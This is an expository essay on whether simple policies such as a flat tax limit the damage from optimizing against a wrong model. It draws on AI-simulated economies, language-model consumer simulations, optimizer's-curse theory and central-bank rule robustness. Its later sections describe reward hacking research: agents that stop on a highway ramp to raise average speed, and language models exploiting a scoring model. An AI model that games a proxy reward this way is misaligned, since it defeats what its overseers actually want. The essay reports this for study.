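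Zheng and colleagues then tested the measured elasticity in a formula by Saez that sets a separate rate for each tax bracket. It extends the flat tax formula by accounting for how many people earn more than a given amount and how much those people earn. The team tried a range of elasticities in the formula, retrained the agents under each resulting tax schedule, and measured social welfare. Welfare was highest at an elasticity of about 3, more than three times the measured value. The result was the same whether they defined welfare as equality multiplied by total income or as a sum of utilities that gave more weight to the poor.

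They attribute much of this gap to trade between the agents. Suppose the government raises the tax rate for incomes between 204 and 510 coins, which only the best builder earns. The builder puts up fewer houses and buys less wood and stone. The price of materials falls, and so do the incomes of the two least skilled agents, although their own tax rate hasn't changed. The formula assumes that a tax rate affects only the people in its own bracket, so it leaves out this loss. Setting the elasticity as high as 3 lowers the rates that the formula gives, which partly corrects for the omission. The value of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the agents' income falls by 3 percent when they keep 1 percent less.

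The simpler economy supports this explanation. Its 100 workers don't trade, and the formula and the AI planner produced almost the same tax schedule there. But trade may not explain the whole gap. High earners in the trading economy also learned to move income between years so that more of it was taxed at low rates, and the formula doesn't account for that either.

For a flat tax, 0.87 may be the right elasticity. Zheng and colleagues measured it by changing everybody's tax rate and adding up everybody's income, so it already includes what the collectors lose when the builder buys less. Agents also gain nothing by moving income between years if the rate never changes. To maximize revenue from a flat tax, a designer would set the rate at 53 percent if the elasticity were 0.87 and at 25 percent if it were 3. If the elasticity is 0.87 at every rate, the lower tax would raise 29 percent less.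 An elasticity that works well for one type of policy can therefore be badly wrong for another, even in the same population.

Karten and colleagues also compare their AI planner with Saez's formula, but they don't have an independent measure of the elasticity. They describe the benchmark as using an elasticity that they estimated by regression and put into the formula once, at the start. But for the version with seven tax brackets, they couldn't estimate a single elasticity and instead tried many variations of the tax schedule. They kept the one with the highest welfare, which was 10 percent higher than under the AI planner's schedule. For the version with three brackets, they estimated elasticities from small changes around the schedule that the AI planner had already found. They argue that the formula needs such a starting point because the elasticity changes with the tax rates.

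This comparison reasonably tests whether the planner found a good tax for its simulated workers, but it can't test whether those workers respond as real people would, because the planner and the benchmark both rely on the same simulated workers.

### Language models as consumers

Several researchers have compared language models with real respondents. The tests described here concern prices, spending and attitudes, so they provide only indirect evidence about tax elasticities.

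In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) tested whether simulated consumers could help a shop set a price and decide how much to stock. They used a survey in which 488 people reported how often they bought themselves small treats and how much they had spent on the most recent one. They treated the amount spent as the most a person would pay, and calculated demand from it at seven prices between 10 and 600 yuan. They set aside the answers of 97 people for the final test.

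A language model that had not been trained on the survey predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month at 300 yuan (about $43), the price that maximized its predicted profit. The same calculation for the 97 real people gave 0.317. A shop that used the prediction to order stock for 1,000 customers would have had about 880 items left over.

A simulation that overstates demand nearly fourfold at every price can still get the elasticity right, because it predicts the correct percentage change in demand when the price changes. The untrained model chose the same price as the researchers' best method, which used models trained on the survey, but the untrained model lost money because it ordered too much stock. The agreement on price may be partly luck, since there were only seven prices to choose from. Huang and colleagues also point out that their test doesn't measure the causal effect of a price.

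An error in what people are willing to pay distorts the elasticity more. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which Brand and colleagues asked language models about laptops. GPT-3.5 overstated what people would pay for a built-in projector about threefold, but its estimates for storage and memory were only 64 to 90 percent of the human values. No single correction factor would have fixed both errors. GPT-4o, a later model, came close to the human values for the projector, so the errors of older models may not carry over to newer ones.

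To see how such an error affects a subsidy, suppose that solar panels cost $200, and that the highest price each person would pay for one is spread evenly between $0 and $300. A third of people buy a panel. A subsidy of $30 raises this to 43 percent, so sales grow by 30 percent. Now suppose the simulated people value panels three times as highly. Without a subsidy, 78 percent buy one, and with it 81 percent do, so sales grow by only 4 percent. Most of the simulated people would have bought a panel anyway, so the designer would conclude that subsidies barely work.

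A language model may also infer more from a price than researchers intend, a problem George Gui and Olivier Toubia described in 2023. In an experiment with real shoppers, researchers can change the price of a drink while keeping the shop and the other drinks the same. If a prompt gives a language model a higher price, the model may answer as if the shop were also expensive or rival drinks also cost more. Its answer then reflects these differences as well as the price. Similarly, a prompt that mentions an income tax of 70 percent might make a model answer as if the worker lived in another country or decade, with different public services and attitudes to tax.

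Simulating more people doesn't solve these problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S2-MAS*, simulated how 12 million households would respond to more ambitious purchase plans combined with higher credit limits. Each household made a choice with and without the change, and the simulation took about four hours. But in a separate test on 1,060 real households, a related model's average forecast was 19.7 percent below what the households had spent. That test covered only the level of spending, so it doesn't show whether the simulated households responded realistically to the extra credit.

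### Which errors cancel out?

Language models seem to make idiosyncratic errors, which partly cancel under a flat tax. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with people's answers to surveys about social attitudes in the United States and values in 63 countries. The models exaggerated the differences between groups two- to fourfold. For example, political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

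If language models also exaggerated the differences between groups' responses to taxes, the average elasticity could still be right. Suppose two groups have equal total incomes and elasticities of 0.4 and 0.6. A simulation could triple the difference between them, giving 0.2 and 0.8, and still produce the correct average of 0.5.

Other evidence points to errors that the whole simulated population shares. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) discusses "digital twins", language models that answer as a particular real person after being given detailed information about them. In tests by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of 164 measures. Twins with a full profile scored 74.8 percent for accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for those with only 14 demographic facts and 73.4 percent for those with no personal information. The answers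 therefore seem to come mostly from the language model, not the profile. If the model is wrong about how people respond to taxes, every twin is likely to share the error.

Better data and methods may reduce this problem. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. In their best version, the twins' answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the real ones, compared with about 0.20 in tests by Peng and colleagues, which used different questions. But a high correlation only means that people who give higher answers tend to have twins who do too. The twins could perfectly match the real ranking of how hard people work and still all respond too weakly to a tax.

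The design of a simulation can also cause errors that all the simulated workers share. Every worker responds too weakly to taxes if wages are fixed and there are no deductions, and is likely to respond too strongly if every prompt states the tax rate. These errors could offset each other, but only by luck. Giving the workers more varied biographies would not remove them.

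## Does having only one parameter limit the damage a wrong model can do?

A single tax rate stops a designer from exploiting a simulation's mistakes about particular groups, but the designer can still exploit a mistake about everybody. Some general results from research on AI systems show when restricting the choice of policies rules out harm entirely. They don't quite cover the flat tax, which needs its own short proof.

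### When a wrong goal is safe to optimize

The theory first dealt with AI systems that had the wrong goal rather than the wrong model. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its developers write the reward as a stand-in for what they want. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when developers can safely optimize such a stand-in. They call the stand-in and the true goal hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, improving the stand-in cannot make the true outcome worse.

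One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never earns more reward by choosing a plan that the owner likes less. If it is rewarded only for the attic, it will choose to clean the attic over the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

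Safe stand-ins become very rare when the AI system can choose its actions at random. A policy is then a list of probabilities, one for each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues consider sets of policies that contain an open subset, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy with only slightly different probabilities. On such a set, a stand-in is safe only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal does, or if either the stand-in or the true goal scores all policies equally. The same result holds when developers consider only nearly optimal policies, because the set of all such policies also contains an open subset.

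If the set of possible policies is finite, however, like the robot's eight cleaning plans, Skalse and colleagues prove that some safe stand-in always exists, even among those that don't match the true goal exactly. They conclude that developers who optimize rewards have to prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or limiting optimization. This is probably the best theoretical argument for simple rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the developers have found a safe stand-in. For example, the reward for cleaning only the attic was hackable even though the robot had just eight plans.

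Flat taxes fall between these cases. There are infinitely many rates between 0 and 100 percent, but the designer can change only the rate, so the set contains no open subset of the policy space when policies can vary in more than one way. A stand-in can be safe or unsafe on infinite sets of this kind. Suppose policy A is truly better than B, and B is better than C, while the stand-in treats B and C as equally good and A as better than both. Skalse and colleagues show that this stand-in is safe when the designer can choose A or any random mixture of B and C, but unsafe on a different set of mixtures.

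### From wrong goals to wrong models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result from wrong goals to wrong models. On any set of policies that contains an open subset, a model is exploitable unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or are all equally good in one of them. Like the result for wrong goals, this covers only problems with a finite number of situations and actions.

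The extension to wrong models needed a new proof. When only the goal is wrong, the model still has the right frequency for each situation under each policy, and the error is in how much each situation counts. A wrong model also changes those frequencies. The new proof therefore looks at small changes in policy. If a small change improves the outcome in the model but worsens it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists anywhere in the open subset, the model must rank every policy correctly.

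The number of parameters matters because a designer with several can trade one off against another. Suppose two groups of equal size each have an average income of $50,000, a tax rate of 30 percent and a real elasticity of 0.5. One more percentage point of tax would actually raise about $393 per person from either group. In the simulation, the elasticity is 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, so the extra point appears to raise $479 per person from the first and $307 from the second.

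A designer who can set the two rates separately might raise the first group's rate by 1 point and cut the second group's by 1.2 points. For each pair of people, one from each group, simulated revenue rises by about $110 and real revenue falls by about $79. The model is therefore exploitable at today's rates, even though both rates are well below the revenue-maximizing level in the simulation and in reality. A designer with a single rate can't move the two groups' rates in opposite directions. Raising the flat rate a little from 30 percent increases both simulated and real revenue.

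So having only one parameter removes some opportunities for exploitation, but not those where the model and reality disagree about which way to move that parameter. All the illustrations in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* are of this type. An agent moves between three states and earns a point for each step it spends in one particular state. It chooses between two actions, and its policy is a single number, θ, the probability of taking the first action in any state. In a reference model, a higher θ is always better. One alternative model mixes some uniform randomness into the reference model. It gives the wrong probabilities but still ranks every θ correctly.

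A computer search over random models found two others that are exploitable. An agent can earn at most 10 points, with later steps counting for less. The size of a reversal is the amount by which a model and the reference model can disagree about which of two policies is better. The largest reversal is 0.66 points for the first model and 4.35 for the second. The second model's probabilities are closer to the reference model's, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily safer.

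The same paper proves that if the effects of a set of policies lie along a straight line, any two goals that rank the policies differently are hackable, unless one goal is indifferent among them. The value of such policies changes at a constant rate along the line, so two goals agree about every pair of policies or about none. This result concerns wrong goals rather than wrong models of behavior, and it doesn't carry over directly to a flat tax, because revenue follows a curve as the tax rate rises. A designer with the wrong elasticity can rank rates of 30 and 40 percent correctly and still rank 70 and 80 percent incorrectly.

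For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no counterpart to the guarantee for wrong goals. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing and one falls in between, however the world works. No model can rank these three policies wrongly, so there can't be a model that ranks them wrongly but is still safe. This failure is harmless, and a menu of flat taxes can have the same property. If a designer who wants revenue may choose only 10, 20 or 30 percent, any constant elasticity below 3 puts the three rates in the same order, and all the economists' estimates given earlier are below 3.

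### A proof for the flat tax

Suppose that, both in the model and in reality, welfare rises with the tax rate up to some best rate and then falls. Let the best rate be *a* in reality and *b* in the model, with *b* higher than *a*.

Of any two rates from *a* to *b*, the higher is better in the model because it is closer to the model's peak at *b*, but worse in reality because it is farther from the real peak at *a*. The model therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order. If *b* is lower than *a*, the same argument applies to the lower rate.

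A flat tax has a single peak whenever the elasticity and the welfare weight are constant. The net gain from a slightly higher rate is proportional to

(1 − ḡ) − e × τ / (1 − τ).

The fraction τ/(1 − τ) grows with the rate, so for any ḡ below one the net gain from raising the rate starts positive and falls steadily, changing sign only once. Welfare therefore has a single peak. Its location depends on the elasticity e, so any error in e puts the model's peak at a different rate from the true one. A flat tax is therefore exploitable whenever the elasticity is wrong, even though it has only one parameter.

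In other simulations, welfare may peak at several tax rates. If simulated workers suddenly become dissatisfied at a certain rate, like the entrepreneur in Karten and colleagues' simulation, welfare could have a second peak just below that rate. The proof still applies to any range of rates over which welfare rises in the model and falls in reality.

Getting the peak right doesn't rule out exploitation either. In the earlier example, real revenue peaks at a rate of 67 percent and is lower at 87 percent than at 47 percent. A model with the same peak but a gentler fall above it could rank 87 percent over 47 percent. But a designer who chooses the peak rate would lose no revenue.

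The damage from exploiting a model's error can also be trivial. If the simulated elasticity is 0.49 and the real one is 0.5, a designer who wants to maximize revenue sets the tax rate at 67.1 percent instead of 66.7 percent and loses less than $2 per person. The size of the loss therefore matters more than whether the model can be exploited.

### How much can the designer lose?

A simple bound limits the regret. Let W(p) be the real welfare from a policy p, M(p) its welfare in the model, and D the largest gap between the two over all the policies that the designer may choose. Let p* be the policy that is really best and p′ the one that is best in the model. Then

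W(p*) − W(p′) = [W(p*) − M(p*)] + [M(p*) − M(p′)] + [M(p′) − W(p′)].

The first and last brackets are model errors, so neither can exceed D. The middle bracket can't be above zero, because p′ scores highest in the model. Regret is therefore at most 2D. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (Van de Poll, 2026) uses a version of this bound for managers choosing between ways to reorganize, and adds a term for cases where the search misses the highest-scoring policy.

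The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. What matters is the largest error among the permitted policies, and for a wrong elasticity this depends on how far they are from the rate at which the model was calibrated. With a simulated elasticity of 0.1 and a real one of 0.5, the ratio of simulated to real revenue is

(0.7 / (1 − τ))^0.4.

The simulation gives the correct revenue at today's tax rate of 30 percent. It overstates revenue by 0.6 percent at a rate of 31 percent, by 35 percent at 67 percent and by 126 percent at 91 percent.

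The table shows how results change for the same designer, who starts at 30 percent and wants revenue, as the range of permitted rates widens.

| Highest permitted rate | Chosen rate | Overstatement of revenue per person at that rate | Regret per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | $1,200 | $0 |
| 60% | 60% | $5,700 | $0 |
| 70% | 70% | $9,200 | $90 |
| 80% | 80% | $13,900 | $1,600 |
| 100% | 91% | $20,700 | $6,600 |

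The tax has one parameter in every row, but the regret ranges from nothing to $6,600. The bound is far above the actual regret. With a highest rate of 80 percent, for example, the bound is $27,800. One reason for the gap is that the model overstates revenue at the best rate as well as at the chosen rate, and only the difference between these errors can mislead the designer. Regret also leaves out the revenue lost by restricting the range, which is about $4,500 per person when the designer can't go above 40 percent.

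A tax with many parameters and a narrow range of rates can be safer than a flat tax with a wide range. Suppose a designer sets separate rates for 100 groups like the one in the example, but must keep each rate between 25 and 35 percent. If the simulated elasticity of each group is wrong by 0.4 in either direction, the largest gap between simulated and real revenue is about $500 per person. The designer therefore can't lose more than about $1,000 per person, however the errors are spread across the groups.

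*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses similar reasoning to set an upper limit on the size of reversals. The limit holds for every set of policies, so it doesn't depend on the number of parameters either. It depends on how wrong the model is about each step and how far ahead the designer plans. Suppose the model's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most one percentage point in total. If the designer plans about 10 steps ahead, no reversal can exceed 8 percent of the highest possible value. At 100 steps, the limit is 50 percent. If this also applies to taxes, small errors matter more for a rate that stays in place for decades than for one that the government reviews every year.

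A model can also have a small average error and still be very wrong about the policy it leads the designer to choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example where the policy is a single number between 0 and 1. The real benefit rises in a straight line to its maximum at some threshold, then falls to zero at 1. An analyst has unlimited data from randomized trials over the whole range but fits a straight line that never turns down.

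If the threshold is 0.99 and the maximum benefit is 100, the line is typically off by only about 6. But the line keeps rising past the threshold, so the analyst chooses 1, expects a benefit of 99.5 and gets nothing. Fitting a second line to fresh data wouldn't reveal the error, because with unlimited data the two lines would be identical.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They needed it because their policy had only one parameter. When a policy depends on many characteristics of each person, the model can be wrong in many more places, and an optimizer can exploit those errors without any sudden drop. This is a reason to expect simpler policies to do better on the whole, although the example shows that a policy with one parameter can still fail completely.

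*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) derives conditions under which a badly misspecified model still leads to a decision close to the best one. But an error in the elasticity carries over to the chosen rate, because the best rate depends directly on the elasticity.

### One rate or two?

The two groups from the earlier example show when a single rate helps. Both have a real elasticity of 0.5, so the same rate, 67 percent, raises the most revenue from each. A designer who knew this would have no reason to tax them differently.

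If the simulated elasticities are 0.1 and 0.9, a designer who can set separate tax rates chooses 91 percent for the first group and 53 percent for the second. The government then collects 29 percent less than it could from the first group and 6 percent less from the second, or about 17 percent less overall. If the designer has to tax both groups at the same rate, they choose about 74 percent, and the government loses only 2 percent.

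The two errors don't cancel completely. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is the correct 0.5, which would lead to a rate of 67 percent. But as the rate rises, the simulated income of the more responsive group shrinks faster, so it counts for less in the total. At 74 percent, its income is less than half that of the other group, and the elasticity of the two groups' combined income is only 0.35.

If both simulated elasticities are 0.1, limiting the designer to a single rate provides no protection. The designer chooses 91 percent and loses 29 percent whether or not separate rates are allowed.

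| Simulated elasticities | Separate rates | Loss | Single rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 91% and 53% | 17% | 74% | 2% |
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 91% and 67% | 14% | 80% | 7% |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 91% and 91% | 29% | 91% | 29% |

In the middle row, the simulation is right about one group and wrong about the other. With separate rates, the first group is taxed at the best rate and the second at 24 points above its best rate. A single rate of 80 percent is 13 points too high for both groups, but it loses half as much revenue in total as the separate rates do, because losses grow faster than the error in the rate.

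With more groups, a flat tax can average out more of the errors. If the elasticities of 16 equal groups had independent errors with a typical size of 0.4, the error in their average would typically be about 0.1. If all 16 groups shared the same error of 0.4, the average would also be off by 0.4.

The example so far assumes that the two groups are identical in reality, which favors the single rate. Suppose instead that the simulation is right and the groups' real elasticities are 0.1 and 0.9. Separate rates of 91 and 53 percent would then raise about $27,800 per person, while the best flat tax, at 74 percent, would raise $24,300. The flat tax would have zero regret because it is the best in its class, but it would raise $3,500 less per person than the separate rates.

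The flat tax saves almost exactly that much when the differences are imaginary, raising about $22,500 per person compared with $19,000 from separate rates. A designer who wants revenue and thinks the simulated differences are as likely to be real as imaginary would therefore have almost no reason to choose one design over the other. Different numbers would shift the balance, but the choice depends on how far the designer can trust the simulated differences between groups. Switching to a flat tax doesn't resolve doubts about the average elasticity.

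### What fewer options do reduce

Restricting the designer's options helps more reliably against random error. Suppose a designer simulates several tax schedules and chooses the one with the highest estimated revenue. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen schedule is likely to be one whose revenue the simulation overestimated by chance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that the actual result can fall far short of the estimate.

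Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that, on average, the option a designer chooses does no better than estimated. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its real value is at most as high as that option's. The designer's disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its real value, is therefore at least as large as the overestimate of the best option, which averages zero.

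The expected shortfall grows with the number of schedules compared. Suppose all the schedules would really raise the same revenue, and random variation between runs gives each estimate a standard deviation of $200 per person. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, Smith and Winkler's figures imply that the schedule with the higher estimate of two will raise $112 less per person than estimated, on average. The expected shortfall is $170 with three schedules and $308 with ten.

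This shortfall is disappointment rather than regret, because all the schedules in the example are equally good and the designer loses nothing by picking one over another. Regret arises when the options differ in value and the noise hides the best one. With three options whose real values are one standard deviation apart, the designer picks the best one 73 percent of the time. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the expected disappointment in this case at 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22.

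The optimizer's curse affects a flat tax less than its 101 possible whole-number rates might suggest. If the designer tests 60 and 61 percent on the same simulated workers, random variation will move both estimates in the same direction. Smith and Winkler point out that positively correlated errors weaken the curse because they are less likely to change which option wins. But this helps only if the error is about the same size for every option. A wrong elasticity causes an error in estimated revenue that grows with the tax rate, which changes which rate appears best.

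Statisticians have a related result for policies learned from data. They measure the complexity of a policy class by its VC dimension, the largest number of people that its rules can divide into treated and untreated in every possible way. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) derives a limit on regret proportional to the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of people in the data, the same form that earlier researchers found for average welfare. Halving the VC dimension therefore reduces the limit as much as doubling the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, then according to *Model Selection for Treatment Choice* (2016), no method can guarantee how quickly regret will fall as the data grow, unless it makes further assumptions about the population.

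These results concern yes-or-no treatments, so they don't give a number for a flat tax. They also measure regret within a policy class, which *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) notes the policymaker has to choose. More importantly, they assume that the data show how real people respond to the treatment. If the data come from a simulation instead, a smaller policy class brings the designer closer to the best policy for the simulated population without making that population any more like the real one.

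Complicated policies can appear to produce large gains that aren't real, even when the data come from real people. Bastani and colleagues tested a method for matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They created artificial data that resembled the real setting, but in which no assignment could do better than a random one. The method still appeared to raise employment by around 60 percent. Because it chose a city for each refugee separately, it could exploit thousands of small prediction errors. A rule that treated everyone alike would have had far fewer errors to exploit.

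Random variation is a smaller worry in a simulation, because extra runs are easy to add. A designer with enough computing power could compare hundreds of complicated schedules with little risk from random variation, but the model's persistent errors would remain.

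## What have experiments found when simple policies were tuned to a wrong model?

Economists test how a policy performs under a model's persistent errors by tuning it in one model and then running it in another that stands in for the real economy. Central-bank interest rates are the longest-studied case. The models in these tests differ in how they assume people respond to policy, much as two tax models may assume different elasticities. Researchers can vary both the number of coefficients in the rule and the model used to choose them.

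### Interest-rate rules with two or three coefficients

A central bank raises its short-term interest rate to bring inflation down and cuts it to support output. It can do this by a simple rule, a term that Williams, in *Simple Rules for Monetary Policy*, uses for rules in which a small set of variables determines the rate. The rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 has two coefficients. One sets how strongly the rate responds to inflation and the other how strongly it responds to the output gap, which is the percentage difference between actual output and the economy's potential. Many later rules add a third coefficient that carries over part of last quarter's rate, so that the rate moves gradually:

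i = ρ × i₋₁ + (1 − ρ) × π + α × π + β × y.

Here i is the interest rate, i₋₁ is last quarter's rate, π is average inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, with rates and inflation measured from their normal levels. The designer chooses ρ, α and β. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. If π rises by one percentage point and stays there, the central bank raises its rate by 1.2 points in the first quarter, 1.9 points by the second and eventually 3 points. Each percentage point of extra output adds 1.1 points in the first quarter.

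### Do extra coefficients make a rule more fragile?

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1998), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, compared rules across four models of the American economy, some with more than 100 equations. They looked for rules that kept inflation and output steady without making interest rates too volatile. Two simple rules tuned to the Federal Reserve staff's model performed nearly as well in each of the other three models as the best three-coefficient rule for that model.

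They then took rules with 8 or 12 coefficients from one of the smaller models. These rules had only a slight advantage in their own model. In two of the other models, they came fairly close to the best three-coefficient rules, but in the third, Taylor's multicountry model, they did much worse. According to the abstract, complicated rules "typically perform poorly in the other models", which is an overstatement because the rules clearly failed in only one of the three. In the body of the paper, they describe complicated rules more cautiously as "somewhat less robust".

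Overfitting explains the failure. The four models imply broadly similar policies for a central bank, but they differ in how spending and prices behave from quarter to quarter, and a rule with 12 coefficients can fit those details.

Levin and colleagues found the largest gain in these tests when they fixed ρ at 1 instead of 0. The designer sets two numbers in either case, so the gain did not come from adding coefficients. In the Federal Reserve model, fixing ρ at 1 could lower the standard deviation of output by a percentage point. But people in all four models look ahead, and Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson found that rules with ρ at 1 typically destabilize a model in which people look only at the past. A designer who fixed ρ at 1 because of the results from the first four models would therefore have built the assumption that people look ahead into the policy class before choosing any coefficients.

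Removing a coefficient can also make a rule more fragile. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (2001) studied rules that respond to a forecast of inflation instead of its current level. They tuned versions with and without an output response to Taylor's model, for a policymaker who cares three times as much about inflation as about output. In the other three large models, losses exceeded those of the best standard rule by 17 to 22 percent with the output response, and by 48, 179 and 204 percent without it. Some economists had argued that the output response was unnecessary because a forecast far enough ahead already takes output into account.

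The shorter rules did badly because, with fewer coefficients to tune, they reacted aggressively to inflation forecasts further ahead and carried over little of the previous interest rate. In several models, this allowed expectations to become self-fulfilling, so that inflation and output could swing simply because people expected them to. When Levin and colleagues tuned the shorter rules to the model with the most sluggish inflation and output, this problem arose in all three other models whenever the policymaker cared about output at all.

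### When coefficients from one model destabilize another

Thomas Sargent suggested that the first four models might have given comforting results mainly because they were so similar. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore chose three that differ more sharply. Spending and prices depend entirely on what people expect in the forward-looking model, entirely on the past in the backward-looking model, and on both in the third.

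The loss in these tests is a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the output gap and changes in the interest rate. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds the lowest one attainable in each model, with equal weights on inflation and the output gap and half that weight on changes in the interest rate. A fully optimal rule can use any combination of past and expected values of inflation, output and interest-rate changes. By the same measure of loss, the United States did about 125 percent worse in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams therefore regard an excess of 25 or even 50 percent as satisfactory and one well above 100 percent as unacceptable.

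| Rule | Model used to choose it | Excess loss, forward-looking model | Excess loss, mixed model | Excess loss, backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully optimal | Forward-looking | 0% | 84% | Unstable |
| Fully optimal | Mixed | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Fully optimal | Backward-looking | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| Three coefficients | Forward-looking | 4% | 48% | Unstable |
| Three coefficients | Mixed | 24% | 10% | 581% |
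| Three coefficients | Backward-looking | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| Two coefficients | All three | 51% | 34% | 4% |
| Three coefficients | All three | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Six coefficients | All three | 25% | 16% | 11% |

The three-coefficient rule for the forward-looking model has a ρ of about 1.5. If inflation rose by one point and stayed there, the central bank would raise its rate by 1 point in the first quarter, for a total increase of 2.5 points by the second, 4.8 by the third and 8.1 by the fourth. People in the forward-looking model expect these increases and cut their spending at once, so inflation falls and the later increases never happen. In the backward-looking model, nobody anticipates anything, and a change in the rate takes several years to have its full effect. The central bank therefore keeps raising the rate long after it is high enough, then keeps cutting it long after it is low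 enough, and the swings grow without limit.

Simple rules do not consistently protect against a wrong model here. When both rules are chosen for the mixed model, the three-coefficient rule does far better than the fully optimal one in the forward-looking model (24 percent against 144 percent) but far worse in the backward-looking model (581 percent against 68 percent). Rules of either kind chosen for the forward-looking model are unstable in the backward-looking one.

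A rule without ρ can also be unstable in the backward-looking model. One example is the best two-coefficient rule for the forward-looking model when the policymaker gives jumps in the interest rate a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. That rule raises the rate by 20.6 points for every percentage point of extra output.

The last three rows use coefficients that minimize the average loss across the models. With three coefficients, the loss in each model is at most 26 percent above the lowest attainable in that model. Using six adds almost no benefit, but it doesn't make the rule fragile either, because details that help in only one model have little effect on the average. Using only two gives better results in the backward-looking model but noticeably worse results in the other two.

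The results also depend on how the models are combined. Levin and Williams also chose coefficients to minimize the largest of the three losses. Losses in the mixed model are high under any rule, so this method mostly favored that model and left the loss in the backward-looking model 89 percent above its minimum.

### Why some compromises fail

Whether a good compromise exists depends on how quickly losses grow as a coefficient moves away from its best value. Levin and Williams borrow the engineering term *fault tolerance* for this and illustrate it with a one-coefficient rule. Suppose the best value differs between two models. If losses rise slowly around both best values, a value in between, or even one model's best value, works well in both models. If losses rise slowly in only one model, the designer should stay close to the other model's best value. If they rise steeply in both, every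 value is bad in at least one model.

With the weights used in the table, a wide range of coefficients works in all three models. The main restriction comes from the backward-looking model, where ρ shouldn't exceed about 0.75. But if the central bank cares only about inflation and steady interest rates, the best response to output differs greatly between models. In the backward-looking model, the bank can influence inflation only by first changing output, so it has to respond strongly to the output gap. In the other two, it can also influence inflation through expectations, and the best response to output is close to zero. With these preferences, the best compromise has an average loss about 60 to 75 percent above the minimum.

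Flat taxes, as in the earlier example, tolerate moderate errors in the elasticity but not a simulated value close to zero.

Levin and Williams also ran the compromise rules in five models they hadn't used to choose the coefficients. With the same weights as in the table, the losses were 5 to 52 percent above the lowest attainable, a result they call reasonable "although not stellar". This is a better test than checking a rule in the models used to choose its coefficients. But economists built all eight models to describe the same American economy, and none of the tests shows what would happen if every model had the same fault.

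Allowing for uncertainty within a single model can make the problem worse. Marc Giannoni looked for a rule that would withstand errors in the forward-looking model's parameters, and he used the parameters' estimated standard errors to judge how large those errors might be. His rules carried over even more of the previous interest rate than the optimal rule did, and Levin and Williams found that rules of this type destabilize the backward-looking model. The standard errors measure sampling noise, which is small compared with the disagreement about whether people look ahead.

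Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005), in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*, found a similar contrast in a more detailed model. A simple rule that stabilizes only wage growth came close to the optimal policy and held up well when they varied the model's parameters. But the optimal policy changed a great deal with the assumptions about how employers and workers set wage contracts. A designer could confirm that the wage rule performs well at every plausible parameter value and still be using the wrong description of the labor market.

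### Learning systems with the wrong goal

AI researchers have studied the related question of whether a more capable system does more damage when its goal is wrong. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 in four simulated settings, including traffic control and the response to a pandemic. They gave learning agents a flawed reward and tracked their performance on the intended measure as well. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks, the length of training and how finely the agents could control their actions.

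The more capable agents often earned a higher reward but did worse on the intended measure. In one traffic simulation, the agent drove a car about to join a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged, but those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway. Average speed went up, but so did the average journey time, which was what the researchers cared about. The behavior changed abruptly as the networks grew, so tests on the smaller ones would have given little warning.

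In 2023, by contrast, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that a larger language model exploited errors in a scoring model about as much as a smaller one did. They used one scoring model in place of human judgment and trained other models to imitate its scores. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the original model's score rose at first and then fell. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from this optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between the imitation's score and the original's was about the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that more capacity doesn't always mean more exploitation.

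In both studies the goal was wrong but the model was not, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of restricting a tax to one rate when the elasticity is wrong.

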